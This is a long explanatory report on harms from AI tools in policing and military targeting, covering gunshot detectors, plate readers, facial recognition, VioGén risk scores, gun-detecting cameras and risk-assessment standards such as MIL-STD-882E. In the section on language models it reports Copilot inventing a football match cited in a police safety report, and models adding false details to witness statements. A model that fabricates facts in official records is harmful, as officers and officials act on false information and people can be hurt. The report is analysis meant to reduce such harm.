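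ShotSpotter alerts can endanger people because they send officers to look for a gunman. In January 2024, Chicago officers answering an alert heard a firework go off, and one of them shot at an unarmed boy but missed. Correct alerts can also be dangerous. In March 2021, a Chicago officer responding to one chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo and killed him less than a second after he dropped a handgun.

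Alerts can also affect how officers treat people who were nowhere near a reported shot. The Chicago Office of Inspector General matched 1,056 alerts to at least one police stop and found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert. Many of the unmatched reports it sampled referred to how often alerts occurred in the area. If officers treat frequent alerts as grounds for suspicion, unconfirmed alerts make later encounters there more tense.

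### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and compares it with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. It can misread a character, or read the plate correctly and match it to the wrong record. In a trial in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018, misreads accounted for more than a third of the alerts. The share can be this high even if the software reads nearly all plates correctly, because stolen cars are rare.

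In 2009, an automated number plate reader in San Francisco misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7, and officers handcuffed her at gunpoint. The misread number matched a stolen grey truck, but Green was driving a dark red Lexus. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, a reader read the plate on Brittney Gilliam's car correctly, but the stolen vehicle with that number was a motorcycle from Montana. Police stopped the car with guns drawn and made Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, lie face down in a car park. Aurora later paid $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

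Anyone who compared the car with the record could have caught either mistake. Catching them required only a rule that officers confirm the plate, the state and the type of vehicle before treating the driver as a thief, not better software.

That rule doesn't help when the record is out of date. In 2018, police in California stopped Brian Hofer at gunpoint in a rental car that had once been reported stolen. The car had since been recovered but was still listed as stolen, so the plate, state and model all matched.

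### Facial recognition

Police use facial recognition to identify someone in a photograph after a crime or to look for wanted people in a crowd. The error rates for these two uses differ so much that one can't be used to estimate the other.

Facial recognition software compares a photograph from an investigation with a large collection of faces and lists the closest matches. It can list lookalikes even if the culprit's face isn't in the collection. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people 95–97% of the time if his department relied on it alone. The Policing Project counts three people whom Detroit police arrested after wrong matches. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her in 2023 for a carjacking. After about 11 hours in custody, she needed hospital treatment for dehydration.

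The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff's photograph from a set. Her selection was not independent confirmation of the facial match, because the software had chosen her for her resemblance to the suspect. A witness who then sees her among five people chosen in some other way is quite likely to pick her. Evidence that doesn't involve the face is a much better check on a match. In New York in 2025, police held Trevis Williams for more than two days after a facial match, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

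In live facial recognition, London's Metropolitan Police use cameras in busy streets to compare passers-by with a watch list. The EU's AI Act allows this practice only in narrow circumstances. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts. It counted ten alerts as false, or 0.0003% of faces and 0.5% of alerts, which are low rates of false alerts for a system that searches crowds. The force has no comparable count of wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

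An officer near the camera also compares the two faces before stopping anyone, and most London officers don't carry guns. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the system wrongly flagged near London Bridge in 2024, says officers held him for almost half an hour and threatened to arrest him. The same false alert could be far more dangerous in a city where every officer is armed.

### When software rates a victim's danger too low

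Spain's VioGén system, in use since 2007, estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer takes the woman's statement and answers a questionnaire. The version used until 2025 had 35 questions, on matters such as weapons, threats, jealousy and earlier violence. A statistical formula turns the answers into a rating of negligible, low, medium, high or extreme risk. The rating determines how much protection she gets, from occasional phone calls to a constant guard.

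Officers may raise VioGén's rating if they think the woman is in more danger. The research group Eticas reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases, so in practice the rating is usually final, although it is formally advisory.

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly beat her. The VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low, and police released him. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe* (New York Times, 2024) describes the case and also reports on a judicial review of 98 women killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk.

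The 56% figure does not show that VioGén does worse than chance, because about 83% of women in active cases in 2024 had those ratings.

| Rating | Share of active cases | Share of the 98 women killed |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83% | 56% |
| Medium or higher | 17% | 44% |

If the mix of ratings was the same when these women died, women rated medium or higher were killed by men at nearly four times the rate of women rated lower (44/17 divided by 56/83). The rating therefore gave some indication of risk, even though most of the victims had low ratings. A system that rated 99% of women as low risk could easily have a larger share of deaths in that group and still sort women well by risk.

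Police protection also distorts the comparison, because good protection lowers the death rate in the higher-risk groups and makes the ratings look less accurate than they are. If VioGén correctly rates a woman's risk as extreme and a police guard keeps her husband away, she survives, and her outcome looks the same in the records as that of a woman who was never in danger. The true gap in danger may therefore be wider than fourfold.

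A better measure is how often men attack again at each rating. The Times reported, citing the Interior Ministry, that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated low had reported further harm. The rates rise with the rating, as they should, but 8% is not negligible in the ordinary sense. The true rates are probably higher, because many women don't report a second attack, particularly if the police did little after the first. A fair test would also compare VioGén's ratings with predictions by officers who haven't seen them.

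In January 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2, which abolished the negligible rating, so every woman with an active case now has at least a low rating and the protection that comes with it. This is a sensible response to the 8%, but moving women up a category doesn't improve how well the system sorts them by risk, and a large low-risk group will probably still contain many of the women who are later killed. How much the change helps depends on whether the police have enough officers to give the extra women real protection.

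### Language models in reports and case files

A risk score is only as accurate as the answers used to calculate it, and language models could soon supply those answers. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years, many of them already in trials. One is completing a domestic abuse risk assessment from an interview transcript. Others include summarising intelligence reports, translating statements and finding passages where witnesses support each other's accounts.

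Suppose a woman says, "He's never hit me, but last week he put his hands round my neck." If the model records only that the man has never hit her, the form omits strangulation, one of the strongest known warnings that a man may kill his partner. The scoring formula would then apply its rules correctly to a false answer. An officer who was in the room might notice the omission, but a colleague who reads only the form would have no reason to look for it.

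Calder and colleagues give the example of a model that adds invented details to a witness statement, making a weak case look strong. They are concerned with cases that wrongly go ahead or wrongly collapse, and do not study injuries. But if the model added a knife to the statement, the arresting officers would expect the suspect to have one. Connecting a model to a police force's own documents reduces such inventions but does not eliminate them, because the search can retrieve the wrong document.

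Police have already used a false AI-generated claim in advice on public safety. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave Birmingham officials a report on the risks of admitting supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match. The report cited an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. The officials barred the supporters. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had produced the false claim. The report also contained other errors, so the invented match may not have changed the officials' decision.

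There is little evidence on how often this happens. Hertfordshire's police tested a tool that drafts witness statements, and evaluators compared its statements with ones written by officers. According to Calder and colleagues, the two sets came from different interviews, so the comparison can't show how often the tool changed a fact that an officer would have kept.

### What turns an error into an injury

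Most false alerts hurt nobody, and whether one does often depends on what officers are told. Taylor (2020) tested this in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, in which 306 US officers responded to a simulated trespassing call. In every version, the man they met pulled a phone from his pocket with the same movement. Of the officers told over the radio that he seemed to have a gun, 62% shot him, compared with 28% of those told nothing further and 6% of those told he was on the phone.

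Officers responding to an alert usually aren't told how uncertain it is. In 2014 a caller in Cleveland told the emergency operator that a boy's gun was "probably fake." The dispatcher didn't pass this on, and an officer fatally shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy gun, within seconds of arriving. The case didn't involve AI, but a dispatcher could make the same omission when software reports a possible gun with a probability attached.

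At Kenwood, the officers studied the picture only after the search, and several correctly concluded that it looked more like a bag than a gun, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Sending officers the picture along with the call would take almost no effort. It might not have been enough by itself, since people who expect a gun are more likely to see one, but it would have given them a reason to hesitate.

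The cancellation failed because of how people viewed and shared the alert. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal opened a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that doing this on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. The lawsuit says the principal then sent the school's police officer a screenshot, which a cancellation in the app could not update.

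A police official had also helped to cancel the alert, so the department had the right information 17 minutes before its first patrol arrived. Simpson recounts the students' allegation that the officers sent to the school hadn't seen that information. A dispatcher could have discovered the cancellation by looking up the alert before sending anyone, whether or not anyone had forwarded it.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and moving everyone from text messages to the app. These are good changes, but people could still miss a cancellation sent through the app. The inspector general also called for training twice a year. The Banner reports that the county said it had trained principals before activating the software, but could not produce any attendance records.

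When an error isn't caught, the harm it can cause depends on police rules for drawing weapons. Aurora's police had trained officers to treat any suspected stolen car as a high-risk stop, with guns drawn and the occupants on the ground. After the Gilliam case, the police chief said officers needed discretion to depart from this. If the rule had required some sign of danger beyond the alert, officers would probably have responded to the same false match by talking to the occupants without drawing their guns.

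An officer who approaches an armed person with a holstered gun may have no time to draw it. This is a strong reason to draw before approaching when a witness has just seen a shooting, but a weaker one when the only evidence is a licence plate number or an alert from a detector with very low precision. Officers can also protect themselves by keeping their distance, taking cover and looking first, which takes seconds and gives them time to discover that an alert is mistaken.

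### Do faster alerts save lives?

Gunshot detection has the best-documented benefits of these tools, because many shootings produce no emergency call. A Brookings Institution study, cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, found that residents of Washington, DC, called emergency services for only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. A victim who is alone may get help only if a microphone detects the shot.

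The strongest evidence that ShotSpotter saves lives appeared in November 2026. Hecke (2026), in *Study*, describes a working paper on more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago between 2010 and September 2024. Victims in areas with ShotSpotter were less likely to die than victims in nearby areas without it, which could amount to about 49 fewer deaths a year. If the system did prevent that many deaths, its cost of $9 million a year works out to roughly $184,000 per death prevented, which is cheap by public safety standards.

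The researchers say the finding isn't conclusive. Chicago had about 2,800 shooting victims a year in that period, so 49 deaths is less than 2% of them. A difference that small could also come from something else that varied between the areas, such as the distance to a trauma hospital or the type of gun.

Other studies give mixed results. New York's auditors calculated that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 98 seconds sooner on average than emergency calls about outdoor gunfire, while publicly available data put the difference at five minutes. *Firearm Acoustic Detection in Hartford, Connecticut* found that 157 gunshot patients took almost the same time to reach hospital whether or not ShotSpotter had detected the shot (19.3 minutes against 18.8). This is weaker evidence against ShotSpotter than it seems, because Hartford's alerts went to the police and not to ambulance crews, and the delay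 may have come from the police having to pass them on.

Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime* reports faster detection and police response in Kansas City and Chicago, but no gain in public safety. One of the evaluators, writing in Vital City, thinks this evidence supports Chicago's decision to cancel its contract in 2024. That contradicts the working paper less directly than it might seem, because a system can fail to prevent shootings and still help some victims survive. University of Michigan (2026) argues that community programmes against violence would be a better use of the money, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

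False alerts may also delay help for other people. New York officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that they could not confirm or found to be false. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that after Chicago removed ShotSpotter, responses to the most urgent emergencies other than gunfire became 4.2 minutes faster in the areas that had used it. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause. The company has an interest in the result, but its objection is valid, because the department might also have hired more officers or changed how it assigned them.

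Chicago is revising a plan to test gunshot detection again, as CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports. If the city switched the alerts on and off in randomly chosen districts, it could compare how many victims died, how long other emergency callers waited and how often officers drew their guns on people who turned out to be unarmed.

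## How can the risk of a particular use be assessed?

A gun detector is nearly harmless if a guard only uses its alerts to choose which screen to look at, but someone can get shot if armed police respond to them. An assessor therefore has to rate a particular use, considering which decision the output informs, who acts on it, where, and with what checks. Kandikatla and Radeljić likewise argue that risk arises when an organisation uses an AI system to answer a specific question, and is not a fixed property of the system.

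The table shows four invented uses of one vehicle detector. Its error rates are the same in every row.

| Use | Who acts on a false detection | Likely harm | Time to catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting old footage | An archivist | A mislabelled clip | Years |
| Choosing which live video to watch | An analyst | A missed ambush on another feed | Minutes |
| Proposing vehicles for attack | A commander | A strike on a family car | Until the weapon hits |
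| Steering a drone that has lost its link | Nobody | A strike on a family car | None |

The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* treats decision support in targeting as a combination of technology, people and institutions, and a change in any of them can change the risk. Accrediting a model, as the NGA did for Maven, therefore doesn't establish that a given use is safe. A unit that halves its review staff needs a new assessment even if the software hasn't changed.

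### The US military's safety standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how Pentagon programmes should find and reduce hazards in weapons and other equipment. It deals with mishaps, events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. Assessors give each hazard a severity and a probability, then read the risk level from a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
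|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A mishap is "catastrophic" if it could kill or totally disable someone or cost at least $10 million. It is "critical" if it could partially disable someone for life, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is "marginal" if it could injure someone badly enough to miss at least a day's work. For likelihood, "occasional" means likely to happen at some time in the life of the item, "remote" means unlikely but possible, and "improbable" generally means a chance below one in a million.

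The top category covers any number of deaths from one up, so a strike that kills one passer-by gets the same severity rating as the one in Minab. An assessor who uses the matrix for targeting should also record how many people could die.

The Department of Defense accepts that probability is a poor basis for assessing software risk, because the chance that a software function will fail is hard to estimate and can't be determined from past data. Its safety standard therefore ranks software by how much control it has. Category 1 software acts without anyone being able to intervene safely. Category 2 leaves time to intervene, category 3 has several independent safeguards, category 4 only influences an operator, and category 5 has no effect on safety. The category and the severity of the possible harm determine how much analysis and testing the developers must do. If they skip the most demanding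 work, the programme has to record the software's contribution to risk as high, and its manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

AI fits this scheme poorly. The most demanding level requires developers to analyse the code, but a learned model's code gives little indication of how the model will respond to a new image. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, conclude that developers probably couldn't complete the required work for an AI function that might kill someone. They advise Navy programmes to reduce the software's control instead. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that engineers normally check software against a specification of what it should do, but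 a learned model's specification is only implicit in its training data.

The 2012 text already instructed programmes to consider dangers to the public. Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023, added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction to identify any requirements for reducing it (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The Pentagon plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust the size of its explosion.

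A working group later found 62 gaps in the standard. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) describes plans for an 882F and then an 882G, subject to approval by the Pentagon's standards council. AI is on the list of topics for 882F, but that revision does not appear to be out yet. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists Change 1 as the latest version.

### Is advice really a low level of control?

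If a decision support system's advice could lead to a death, Nagy and Sivapragasam put that information in category 3 at best. The system may look like category 4 because it only influences an operator, but category 4 covers information related to marginal or negligible harm. A category 3 rating depends on several independent safeguards, and programmes may be tempted to count a human reviewer as one of them.

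Experiments on automation bias show that people who have the final decision can differ widely in how well they guard against AI errors. The West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* rarely followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, so they would have been a useful safeguard. Holbrook's volunteers also had the final decision, but they were almost no safeguard because they gave way in most of their disagreements with a robot that answered at random.

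Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the software belongs in category 2 or even 1, whatever the reviewers' formal role. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* calls decision support tools a neglected source of military risk, and rating them by who formally signs off makes that risk easier to neglect.

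The categories also create a bad incentive. Moving life-or-death software from category 2 to category 3 removes the requirement to analyse its code, which is the work that AI developers find hardest. A programme's managers could try to avoid that work by adding a reviewer, even one who has only 20 seconds per case. Nagy and Sivapragasam's advice to reduce the software's control is sound only if the added check works.

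The standard requires programmes to validate the effectiveness of every safeguard they choose, and that should include reviewers. An assessor could give two groups of reviewers the same cases, showing one group wrong answers from the software and the other no answers. If the share who approve a bad target rises from 10% without the software's answer to 70% with it, the output is driving the decision. Until someone has run such a test, it is safer to rate the software as though there were no reviewer.

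### Finding hazards when nothing has failed

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that come from how the parts of a system interact. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can happen even if no component has failed. In the armed stop at Kenwood High School, for example, a search for broken parts would have found little, because the harm came from how people passed on the alert.

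*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how a US Army safety office fits STPA into the 882E process. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. It then draws a diagram showing who controls what and what information each controller gets back. Next, it asks how each control action on the diagram could be unsafe. Finally, it works out why someone might take an unsafe action.

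A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the decision to send armed officers to a school.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The software misses a real gun, and no patrol comes |
| Somebody takes it when they shouldn't | A patrol comes for a bag of crisps |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The patrol leaves before the dispatcher checks for a cancellation |
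| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Officers keep their guns drawn after finding no weapon |

STPA's main advantage here is that it covers omissions as thoroughly as false alarms. It also covers people outside the organisation, and Mutuel's example lists noncombatants alongside commanders and aircrew as people with something to lose. When the Army applied the method to a planned family of aircraft, it found missing connections between systems and produced new test cases.

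STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is, and Mutuel calls methods of this kind "not a complete solution." *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, proposes a matrix that replaces probability with the effectiveness of the safeguards. This helps if somebody has measured how effective the safeguards are, but otherwise the rating is still a guess.

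### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It starts with a claim, such as "sending patrols on reviewed alerts in these 20 schools will injure no more than one person in ten years." The writer divides this into smaller claims about the number of false alerts, the reviewers, the dispatcher and the officers, and supports each with evidence.

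A safety case lets a critic see what its conclusion depends on. A safety case for the Baltimore cameras would have needed the claim that a cancelled alert cannot bring a patrol. Anyone who asked for evidence of that claim would have had to examine the messages to principals, and a test score for the detector would have been irrelevant.

Kroll and Berzins found that safety cases for AI were still ad hoc in 2022. A safety case also depends on the honesty of its writer, who has usually decided on the conclusion before collecting the evidence. It helps to record, beside each claim, what finding would show it to be false.

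### Influence and consequence

Kandikatla and Radeljić's 2025 framework is quicker to use. An assessor gives a rating of low, medium or high to the system's influence (the weight of its output compared with the other evidence) and to the consequence of a wrong decision. When the consequence is high, the risk is high if the system's influence is high and medium if its influence is low.

Assessing consequence means judging how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether someone could detect the error before the harm occurs. Timely detection should be assessed separately because it distinguishes otherwise similar uses. For example, an officer on the way to a school can check whether a gun alert is false, but nobody can correct a drone that has lost its communications link.

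The framework comes from guidance on medical devices and drugs, and its worked examples are bank loans, student performance and patient scheduling. For the highest risks, it recommends keeping a person in command. This is partly circular for military and police uses, because one of the hazards is that the person accepts the output without checking it. The framework is a good way to decide which uses need a full assessment, but it can't replace that assessment.

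### One sequence

These methods cover different parts of the job, and an agency can combine them in eight steps:

1. Define the decision and what the output contributes to it.
2. List the hazards, including what the system could miss or leave out.
3. Trace the path from each hazard to the people it could hurt.
4. Estimate likelihood and severity for each group at risk.
5. Test the software and its users together in realistic conditions.
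6. Choose safeguards, starting with any that remove the hazard.
7. Have a named official accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.
8. Monitor the use, report incidents and withdraw the system if it crosses limits set in advance.

The order matters most at the beginning, because a team that starts with testing will usually measure what is easy to measure, such as the detector's accuracy, and may never ask what happens to a cancelled alert.

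### A weapon-detecting camera

Suppose a school district wants cameras that look for guns. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

The decision is whether to send armed officers to a school. Nobody has reported a gun, so the alert is the main reason for sending them. Its influence is therefore high, even though a reviewer looks at the image.

To list the hazards, the team can borrow the approach of Calder and colleagues, who went through police uses of language models task by task and considered errors in both directions. They grouped the risks under outputs, inputs, evaluation and systems engineering. For the camera, examples of these might be, in order, a phone flagged as a gun, a lens knocked out of position, a test that used only daytime footage, and a cancellation that doesn't reach everyone. Omissions include a gun the camera misses and a school that employs fewer guards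 because it relies on the cameras.

The main path to harm runs from a false alert through the reviewer and the dispatcher to an encounter with armed officers. The team multiplies the number of false alerts by the share that continues at each step:

20,000 false alerts × 5% passed by reviewers × 50% leading to an armed response × 1 injury per 1,000 responses = 0.5 injuries a year

| | Reviewers pass 5% | Reviewers pass 30% |
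|---|---|---|
| False alerts a year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passed by reviewers | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Armed responses | 500 | 3,000 |
| Injuries a year | 0.5 | 3 |

The detector is identical in both columns. The sixfold difference comes entirely from the reviewers, whose performance the vendor's accuracy figures don't cover.

Other ways people could be injured need their own estimates. If 1% of the 19,000 alerts that the reviewers cancel still reach the police, as happened at Kenwood, they add about 0.1 injuries a year. Officers and other road users are at risk as well as students. If one urgent drive in 2,000 ends in a crash that injures somebody, 500 responses add another 0.25 injuries.

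To use the 882E matrix, the team must also estimate severity. Suppose one in 20 of the injuries on the main path is fatal. Over ten years, the chance of at least one death is about 22% if reviewers pass 5% of false alerts and 78% if they pass 30%. A 22% chance fits "remote", which makes the risk "serious", and a 78% chance fits "occasional", which makes it "high".

The risk also depends on how many districts the assessment covers. At the 5% pass rate, one district can expect a death every 40 years, but a company that supplies 100 such districts can expect five every two years. The standard defines separate probability levels for a single item and for a whole fleet, and a vendor or a state government should use the fleet levels.

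### Testing the people as well as the camera

Kroll and Berzins warn that performance in the field is necessarily lower than test results suggest, so the district should test in its own corridors and car parks. It could run the cameras and count the alerts for a term with the police link switched off, so that a mistake can't bring a patrol.

During the trial, the district could also plant 100 false alerts among the real ones. If reviewers passed five of them, their true pass rate for false alerts would probably be between about 2% and 11%. This small test would be enough to rule out the 30% in the table if the planted alerts were as convincing as real ones and the reviewers were as busy as usual.

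The district would learn much more slowly by waiting for injuries. By the 3/n rule, 500 armed responses without an injury show only that the injury rate is probably below six per 1,000. Showing that it is probably below one per 1,000 would take about 3,000 responses without an injury, or six years at the lower pass rate. Until then, the district has to rely on earlier signs of trouble, such as how often reviewers pass planted alerts and how often officers draw their guns on unarmed people.

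### Choosing safeguards

MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards by how effective they usually are, from removing the hazard down to procedures and training. If a mishap could be catastrophic or critical, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Human review consists largely of procedures and training, so the ranking is a reason not to use it as the only protection. The table applies the ranking to the camera.

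| Safeguard | Illustrative effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Send alerts only to school staff, not to police | Main path falls from 0.5 injuries a year to 0 | Police hear of a real gun later |
| Raise the threshold, cutting false alerts to 8,000 | 0.5 falls to 0.2 | The software misses more guns |
| Have dispatch software hold any call that matches a cancelled alert | The 0.1 from cancelled alerts falls towards 0 | A wrong cancellation delays help |
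| Send officers the picture, marked "unconfirmed" | 0.5 falls to 0.35 | Officers may be less careful if the gun is real |
| Train reviewers, cutting the pass rate to 4% | 0.5 falls to 0.4 | The effect may fade |

The threshold and the training both reduce the number of armed responses, but the threshold doesn't depend on people staying alert at the end of a shift. The dispatch rule costs little and addresses a failure that has already happened. Removing the police link is the safest choice only if the danger from armed responses outweighs the benefit of a fast one.

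### Accepting and monitoring the risk

Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under 882E, the appropriate authority must accept a known risk before the programme exposes anyone to it, and a representative of the users must formally agree if the risk is serious or high. For the school cameras, the equivalent might be a signed page with the official's name, the estimate, the conditions it assumes and an expiry date. If a later test shows that reviewers pass 30% of false alerts, the actual risk differs from the one the official accepted, and the official must decide again.

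The district should set the conditions for withdrawing the system before anyone has a reason to defend it. It might disconnect the police link if reviewers pass more than 10% of planted alerts in a month, if a patrol responds to a cancelled alert, or if the vendor changes the model without a new test. Incident reports should include near misses. At Kenwood, police held four teenagers at gunpoint but shot no one, so an agency that recorded only gunshot wounds would have no record of the incident to learn from.

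A House subcommittee has proposed a Pentagon programme that would report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and protect people who disclose them, according to a law firm's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The proposal left most of the details open.

### Weighing the benefits

An estimate of harm isn't enough to reject a system that may also save lives. Suppose the cameras spot three guns a year that nobody else would have noticed in time. Suppose also that one in ten of those guns would otherwise have injured two people, and that a warning prevents half of these injuries. The cameras then prevent 0.3 injuries a year (3 × 0.1 × 2 × 0.5). If a quarter of gunshot injuries are fatal, the cameras prevent 0.075 deaths a year.

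| Per year, main path only | Prevented | Caused at 5% pass rate | Caused at 30% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, including fatal ones | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Deaths | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.15 |

At the 5% pass rate, the cameras increase injuries overall but reduce deaths. A district could reasonably approve or refuse them on those figures. At 30%, they increase both injuries and deaths.

The comparison should also include what else the money could buy. An extra guard or a locked side door might prevent as many shootings without sending police to false alarms. If the district raises the alert threshold to reduce false alerts, it also has to recalculate the benefits, because the cameras will detect fewer guns.

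### The same steps for a target nomination

Suppose software proposes buildings for attack. The decision is whether to strike, and the software's output provides both the proposal and much of the evidence for it. The hazards include an outdated record, two files linked by mistake, and a clinic next door that the display doesn't show. The people at risk are residents, nearby troops and anyone who depends on what the strike destroys. Change 1 defines civilian harm to include damage to essential services, so the assessment of a strike on a power station should include the patients in the hospital the station supplies.

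In an illustrative campaign, software nominates 1,000 buildings as targets, and 20 of them (2%) are civilian. If reviewers miss a fifth of those mistakes and crews carry out half of the approved strikes, they hit two civilian buildings. At ten deaths each, that is 20 people. But if the reviewers see only the record that caused the software's mistakes, they may miss all 20, which would raise the expected toll to 100. An assessment should separately count the deaths that the commander foresees and accepts in strikes on genuine targets, because there can be many of them even when the error rate is low.

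A realistic test would give the targeting team old cases with known answers, including 50 buildings whose use had changed since the last record. A first safeguard could be software that blocks a target nomination until someone has compared the record with recent images. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) lists databases of protected sites and AI targeting tools among the places where engineers can reduce civilian harm. It also describes teams that know the civilian surroundings and help planners challenge their own assumptions. A named commander would accept the remaining risk, and the software's nominations would be suspended if a random audit found several outdated records.

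Targeting errors are harder to detect in time than false gun alerts, so more of the effort has to go into checks before launch. Monitoring also has to include investigations on the ground or reports from residents.

### Objections

Critics can fairly say that such estimates multiply guesses together. Suppose the district is sure only that there are 15,000 to 25,000 false alerts a year, that reviewers pass 2% to 30% of them, that 30% to 70% of those passed lead to an armed response, and that there are 0.3 to 3 injuries per 1,000 responses. The result could be anywhere from 0.03 to 16 injuries a year. That range is too wide for an official to approve or reject a system based on its midpoint.

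The calculation is still useful because it shows what to measure. The pass rate accounts for a factor of 15 in the range, the injury rate for a factor of ten, and the other two inputs for a factor of about two each. A few weeks of planted alerts would narrow the largest uncertainty, the pass rate. An assessor who refuses to write down numbers still has to judge the same quantities, but nobody else can check that judgement.

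Multiplying the rates gives the right estimate even though the steps are not independent, as long as each rate comes from the cases that reached that step. The objects that fool a reviewer, for example, are often the ones most likely to fool an officer. A rate taken from other cases can make the estimate wrong. One injury per 1,000 might be right for armed police calls in general, but officers may be readier to shoot if they hear that both software and a trained reviewer have seen a gun. If the rate for those calls is four per 1,000, the estimate rises from 0.5 injuries to two.

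Averages can also hide the fact that reviewers may miss more false alerts when many arrive at once. If most false alerts come in the half hour when students leave school, reviewers have the least time per image when the most people are in view. The team should calculate the risk for that half hour separately instead of relying on a pass rate from quiet mornings.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Armed forces have good reasons not to publish thresholds and error rates that would help an enemy evade or deceive the software. They can give the full assessment to cleared inspectors outside the unit that wants the system, and publish the method, the number of incidents and the conditions for withdrawal. This only partly solves the problem, because the public has to trust the inspectors, and an agency can withhold findings about even a known disaster for a long time, as with the unpublished inquiry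 into Minab.

Assessors often work for people who want approval. In a table of those with an interest in a weapon's safety, Nagy and Sivapragasam describe the programme manager as "pressured to meet military requirement" and accepting the safety risk, the soldier as assuming that the system is safe, and the victim of a mishap as unaware of the hazard. The US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E requires the agreement of a user representative, but this doesn't fully correct the problem, because the representative comes from the command that wants the equipment or will use it.

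An agency can reduce the pressure by having a separate office choose the test cases, control the testing budget and report directly to the official who accepts the risk. Civilians who might be hit also need someone to argue for them. Specialists in civilian harm could do this for targeting, if the Pentagon restored the posts it reportedly cut before the war with Iran.

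## Which rules require such an assessment?

From October 2024 to June 2026, a government-wide rule required US defence and intelligence agencies to assess the risks before using AI for the most dangerous purposes. President Trump then withdrew the rule and ordered a replacement, which does not appear to be public. The Pentagon has a separate review for autonomous weapons, and a European Union law will cover many police AI systems from December 2027. No federal rule requires local police in the US to carry out a risk assessment.

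### The 2024 framework

The White House published the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* alongside NSM-25. The framework covered AI in national security systems, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work.

The framework allowed some of the uses it listed as prohibited if agencies met certain conditions. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, or to detect noncombatants, unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They could not issue an intelligence report based solely on AI outputs without warning the reader. The ban on removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons had no such exception.

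A use was "high-impact" if the output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, including risks to safety. The framework also listed uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact. One was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform decisions that could affect the person's safety, so the framework would have covered a US system that scored people as Lavender does. Another was tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action.

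Proposing buildings for attack was not on the list. Maven could still have met the general test, but an agency could have argued that Maven's recommendation was only one of several bases for a strike. The rule was therefore firmer for software that counts the civilians near a target than for software that proposes the target, the stage at which the Minab strike went wrong.

Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following a set of minimum practices for high-impact uses.

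| Practice | What the agency had to do |
|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and record how it could fail |
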